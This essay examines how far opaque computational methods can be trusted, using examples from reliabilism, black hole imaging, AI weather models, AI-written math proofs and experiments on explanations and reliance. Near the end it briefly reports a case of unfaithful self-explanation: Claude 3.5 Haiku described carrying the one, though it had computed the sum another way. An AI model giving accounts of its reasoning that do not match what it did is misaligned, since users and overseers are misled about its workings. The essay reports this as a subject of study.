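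People who have the track record may still misread it if they lack the right expertise. Durán himself reports Wu and Zhang's AUC of 0.954 as meaning that their classifier is correct about 95 per cent of the time, but an AUC can be high even when many individual classifications are wrong.

Faulty code and careless data handling can corrupt a method's track record. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of data leakage, in which information that a model should not have gets into its test. The problem affected 294 papers across 17 fields. When they corrected the errors in studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, which somewhat supports Rudin. In a simulation, the mathematics can also make the record misleading, because a close match with past data may come from errors that cancel out.

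A trained model's track record can be perfectly accurate and still mislead people about how the model will perform under new conditions if it relies on a shortcut, such as ink marks in an image or the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Training can also produce versions of a model that score alike but behave differently under other conditions, so a track record is evidence only about the version that produced it.

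Reliabilists can answer that none of this refutes their theory. If the record is secret, corrupted or from the wrong population, nobody has shown that the method is reliable. That is fair, but it makes the theory depend heavily on judging which new cases are relevantly similar to the old ones. For a trained model, that judgment often depends on knowing what the model responds to, which people don't know.

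Alvarado (2024) objects in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. Reliabilists already concede part of this in practice, because verification involves examining code, and Durán wants to know whether a program implements sound scientific concepts. Their claim is more defensible if it means that nobody has to survey every step, rather than that people can ignore the artefact's internal features.

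People who trust opaque methods because of their track record could accept Rudin's more modest proposal, which would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her stronger proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Even the stronger proposal would allow an opaque model that missed four tumours in 100 if the best interpretable model missed six. The dispute would then be about whether that difference, measured at one hospital, would hold at the next.

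## What scientific cases and user experiments show

Most systems are opaque in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which kind of opacity makes a result unreliable. It is easier to tell in black hole imaging, because astronomers can use simulations and learned models for separate parts of the work.

### Black hole images and plasma simulations

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) combines radio dishes around the world so that they act like a single dish the size of the Earth. The dishes pick up only a sparse sample of the signal, and many images fit that sample. Imaging programs fill the gaps with general assumptions, for example that the image is smooth. The EHT team runs several programs and trusts the features on which they agree. The results strongly favour a bright ring for both M87*, the black hole in the galaxy M87, and Sagittarius A*, the one at the centre of our own galaxy.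 The positions of the bright spots on the ring vary between methods, so the team does not trust those spots.

These images do not depend on simulations, but astronomers need simulations of the hot, magnetized plasma around a black hole to work out the physics behind the images. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, consider these simulations a more serious problem than machine learning. For Sagittarius A*, the EHT team compared its simulations with 11 facts drawn from observations, such as the size of the source and how much its brightness varies. None of the standard simulations matched all 11, but two matched nine, missing only the two about variability. Six less conventional simulations matched everything at first, but when the team ran them for longer, each failed at least one test.

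Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because nobody can say why they fail their tests, not simply because they fail. The physics may be incomplete, a measurement may be wrong, the team may have applied a test incorrectly, or numerical error may have spoiled a prediction. This is partly mathematical opacity and partly the difficulty that Lenhard and Winsberg describe in climate models, where data count for or against only the model as a whole. For M87*, by contrast, a clear class of simulations reproduces the telescope's observations.

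A model trained on simulations can inherit this problem. PRIMO, a learning method for sharpening EHT images, extracts a set of basic patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes. Combinations of these patterns can reproduce the snapshots, and PRIMO searches for the combination that best fits the telescope's data. That combination also supplies the parts of the signal that the dishes missed. Because fine detail in the simulations correlates with coarser structure, PRIMO can add detail that the telescope cannot resolve. In 2023 its developers used it to make an image of M87* about twice as sharp as the original.

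PRIMO does not use a deep network, and its method is not usually considered opaque. Someone could follow every step and still not know whether the added detail is real, because that depends on whether the simulations model the plasma correctly. If the true state of Sagittarius A* lies outside the range of the simulated snapshots, PRIMO may produce a sharp picture of something that isn't there. Rudin's advice to use readable models would not help much here, because the doubt is about the training data.

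Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method, which PRIMO meets only in part.

| Condition | What it requires | How PRIMO does |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training data | The data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities | Its snapshots vary in several settings, but all come from one type of simulation |
| Bias tracking | Scientists keep track of biases that their own choices may introduce | Its developers have tried other black hole spins, and training images that are not simulations |
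| Benchmarking | Scientists first test the method where other methods have already given results | Met at the telescope's own resolution, but not for finer detail |
| Robustness | The results agree with those of independent methods | Hard to show, because PRIMO uses a mass estimate that rests partly on the same 2017 data |

The first three conditions are enough for new observations of familiar black holes at a familiar resolution. Anything further, such as sharper images from a larger array of dishes, also requires the fourth.

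Their model case for the first three is a search for asteroid trails in the Hubble telescope's archive. Volunteers marked trails by eye, and a network trained on their answers flagged 2,487 more possible trails. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of these without needing to know how the network recognized a trail. However, checking the flagged trails removes only false finds. To learn how many trails the network missed, somebody would have to search a sample of the remaining images.

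The first condition is the hardest to apply because it requires deciding which possibilities are reasonable, and for Sagittarius A* nobody knows which are. Doboszewski and Elder describe a similar difficulty in cosmology. A network learned to estimate the amount of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 per cent, but it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program. The two programs may differ in their physics, but the network is opaque, so it is hard to find out what it relied on.

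Doboszewski and Elder conclude that there is little reason to demand explainable methods once these checks are in place. That seems right for deciding whether to trust a result. It is less convincing when a method has failed a check and needs repair, and they acknowledge that opacity could make the repair harder.

### Accurate forecasts from two kinds of weather model

Forecasters find out within days whether they were right, so they can check opaque methods far more often than astronomers can. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model, IFS, and a learned one, AIFS. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS has errors 5 to 15 per cent lower than IFS for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. Its rain forecasts are as good as those IFS issues up to a day later. It predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better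 but tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is also coarser, at 31 kilometres instead of 9.

ECMWF put the first version of AIFS into operation in February 2025 and followed in July with an ensemble version, which produces many alternative forecasts. AIFS is not independent of physical modelling, because it learned from reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physical model. According to an ECMWF presentation, the quality of these data limits what AIFS can do.

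Researchers disagree about how well learned weather models forecast extremes. In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that these models underestimate how often record-breaking heat occurs and how intense it is. They mostly tested models that give a single forecast. Developers usually train such models to minimize squared error, which favours forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of 40 degrees tomorrow and a 70 per cent chance of 33, given the available information. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 35.1 degrees. A model that always gives this average has a typical error of 3.2 degrees, but it never forecasts 40. Another model might forecast 40 on three such days in ten, chosen at random, and 33 on the rest. Its typical error would be 4.5 degrees, but it would give warning of some of the hottest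 days.

A single run of a physical model is more like the second forecaster. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physical models typically do better if researchers look only at extremes that actually happened, as Zhang and colleagues did. Learned models generally do better if the score penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses. The paper also finds that the models contain similar amounts of information after setting aside miscalibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that two learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, have the advantage in most settings.

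Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoid the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They examined heat over land in 2022 and counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble. For Google's learned model WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9–17 per cent. A statistical correction reduced the IFS figure to 9–16 per cent, but the corrected forecasts predicted about 1.4 records for each one that occurred.

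This study covers one year and one type of extreme. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that learned ensembles also do better for most other variables it examined, even beyond local records. So the claim that learned models generally fail outside the range of past weather is no longer plausible, although they are still weak on cyclone strength.

### The missing butterfly effect

Physical weather models show a kind of sensitivity that the Lorenz equations lack. The smaller a starting error is, the faster it grows, because errors at the scale of storm clouds multiply within hours and then spread to larger scales. This limits what better measurements can achieve. With ordinary chaos, each halving of the starting error might extend useful forecasts by two days, without limit. With the butterfly effect, as meteorologists call this stronger sensitivity, the gains shrink each time, for example:

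$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4\ \text{days}$$

In this example, better measurement could extend the forecast by no more than four days. According to physical models, the real atmosphere can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started six learned or partly learned models from weather states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a detailed physical model, such differences grew quickly in stormy regions and spread. None of the six models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth. Others showed it only because of numerical noise, and in some cases the behaviour depended on whether the model ran on an ordinary or a graphics processor. An effect that depends on the processor can't be a property of the atmosphere, so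 technical opacity could easily have misled anyone who ran the test on one machine.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four models designed to produce ensembles and concluded that they too had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth. At scales of about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, failed most clearly. The other three began with about as much spread at that scale as the physical model, which left little room for growth. These three also failed to move energy from small scales to large ones as the physical model does. Both teams used the same starting date, in June 2021, so repeating the tests on other dates would be worthwhile.

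Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer an explanation that also accounts for the models' accuracy. Training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so a model can learn their average influence without learning how they magnify errors. The team tested this on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full data. Only the networks trained on nearly complete data showed something like the butterfly effect.

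They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, a learned model with versions that use different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version showed rapid, butterfly-like error growth but was useful for only 2 days. This comparison is harder to interpret than the artificial one, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of forecast, and its errors may accumulate for that reason alone. The one-hour version also produced too much variation at the smallest scales.

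Accurate forecasts therefore don't show which type of model represents the atmosphere correctly. Today's forecasts start with fairly large errors, and Selz and Craig report that the butterfly effect would dominate only if these errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. A model that leaves the effect out scores no worse at present and may even score better. Physical models can't provide an independent test either, since much of the evidence for the effect comes from running them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that a learned model isn't wrong just because it disagrees with a numerical one.

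They also have evidence that learned models leave out some of the real physics. They trained a network to predict earlier weather from later weather, and its predictions were useful up to 6.5 days back. Friction and mixing should make this practically impossible, just as nobody can tell from a cup of white coffee where the milk was poured in. The learned system is evidently smoother and more reversible than the atmosphere.

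Nobody can restart the real atmosphere with one tiny change to see what happens. But if measurements improved tenfold, the two kinds of model would predict different gains in forecasting, and forecasters could see which prediction came true. Until then, forecasters have good reason to use the learned model for next week's weather, but scientists have much less reason to rely on it to work out how far ahead weather could ever be forecast.

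### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

People or machines can check a mathematical proof directly, without waiting for events as they must with a weather forecast. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

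The opacity of a proof's source hardly matters once the proof passes this check. The model's weights are secret, and nobody could understand them even if they were published, but Lean checks a proof the same way whatever produced it. As with the checked version of the four-colour proof, mathematicians need to trust only a small checking program.

They must still check that the formal statement means what they intend. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero by convention, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who asked for a natural number other than 5 that gives zero when 5 is subtracted could therefore get a valid proof that 3 is such a number. Such errors are harder to spot in research mathematics, where a statement may depend on dozens of definitions. But a specialist can read the statement and its definitions without following the proof, which is usually much longer.

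People need to check the manuscripts that have no Lean version. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results appeared without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the 722, but that figure is not an error rate, because OpenAI found the problems in its own audit and others may remain.

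If each manuscript took one referee a week, the collection would take about 14 years of work. Readers therefore have to choose where to start, and here the opacity of the source does matter, because they can't judge from the model's record which proofs deserve their time. Some manuscripts are also hard to follow. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) cites a mathematician who said a senior colleague found one so unclear that, as a referee, he would have rejected it at once. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the papers remain subject to independent scrutiny. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

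Secrecy matters most for claims about the model itself. Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but not how much human help the model had in proving it. OpenAI says a single agent produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt, but it has not published the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model and replicate its results.

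A checked proof can also leave mathematicians without understanding in Beisbart's sense. They may know that a theorem holds but be unable to say which assumption could be weakened or whether the method would work on a similar problem.

### Whether explanations help people judge advice

Most people who use a model's advice have no proof checker or years of forecasts to consult, so they have to decide case by case whether to follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. People over-rely on a model when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Many researchers have hoped explanations would reduce both.

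An influential set of experiments, reported in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, gave little support to this hope. In the experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw how the formula weighted each feature, such as floor area, while others saw only its prediction. People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. But seeing the weights did not make people follow good predictions more closely, and it made them worse at noticing when the formula was badly wrong about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people, and drawing attention to the unusual features reduced the problem.

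Later experiments used language models, which can write their own explanations. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers from the model. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the model also cited sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent explanation may only make an answer sound better, but sources and contradictions gave people something to check.

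*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares how experienced tutors and people recruited online judged tutoring decisions with or without a model's suggestions. On questions where the model was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who did not. When the model gave a label without an explanation, tutors got 66 per cent of these questions wrong and online recruits got 75.5 per cent wrong, a moderate difference of a little under half a standard deviation. The sample, inferred from the reported statistics, was just under 100 people. Highlighting the relevant words had no notable effect on over-reliance.

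*AI Knows Best?* counts every wrong answer on these questions as over-reliance, although some people would have answered wrongly without any advice. The comparison therefore needs the group that received no suggestions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, from a preregistered experiment with a model that combines several types of input. Participants relied on the model appropriately in 61.8 per cent of trials when they saw only its overall advice, 63.9 per cent when they also saw a written explanation, and 66.9 per cent when they saw both an explanation and separate advice based on each type of input. Separate advice may help because people can treat disagreement between the inputs as a warning.

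However, the model was right in 75 per cent of trials, so someone who always followed it would have scored better than any of the groups. Part of the gain could therefore come from people following the model more often rather than from better judgement. To tell these apart, researchers have to report separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, as this experiment does.

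The difficulty seems to be general. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with a model did worse on average than the person or the model alone, whichever did better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether the model gave explanations made no significant difference.

These experiments change less about opacity than they seem to. In the apartment study, the "black box" was a simple formula whose weights the researchers had hidden, so the study tested the effect of secrecy, not size. When a language model explains its own answer, its weights remain as hard to understand as before, and the explanation may not match what it computed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum, for example, described carrying the one, although the model had computed the answer another way. Experiments that give people such explanations test how they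 respond to persuasive text, and can't show what they would do with a faithful account of the model's workings.

These experiments also don't cover learning opacity, since participants don't choose between versions of a model from different training runs. They don't test technical or mathematical opacity, or the dependence of specialists on one another in a large team. Researchers could test mathematical opacity by giving flood engineers simulated river heights, some badly wrong because the grid was too coarse. Half of the engineers would also see how the result changed on a finer grid. If that half rejected more of the wrong heights but no more of the right ones, that would be evidence that this kind of information helps.
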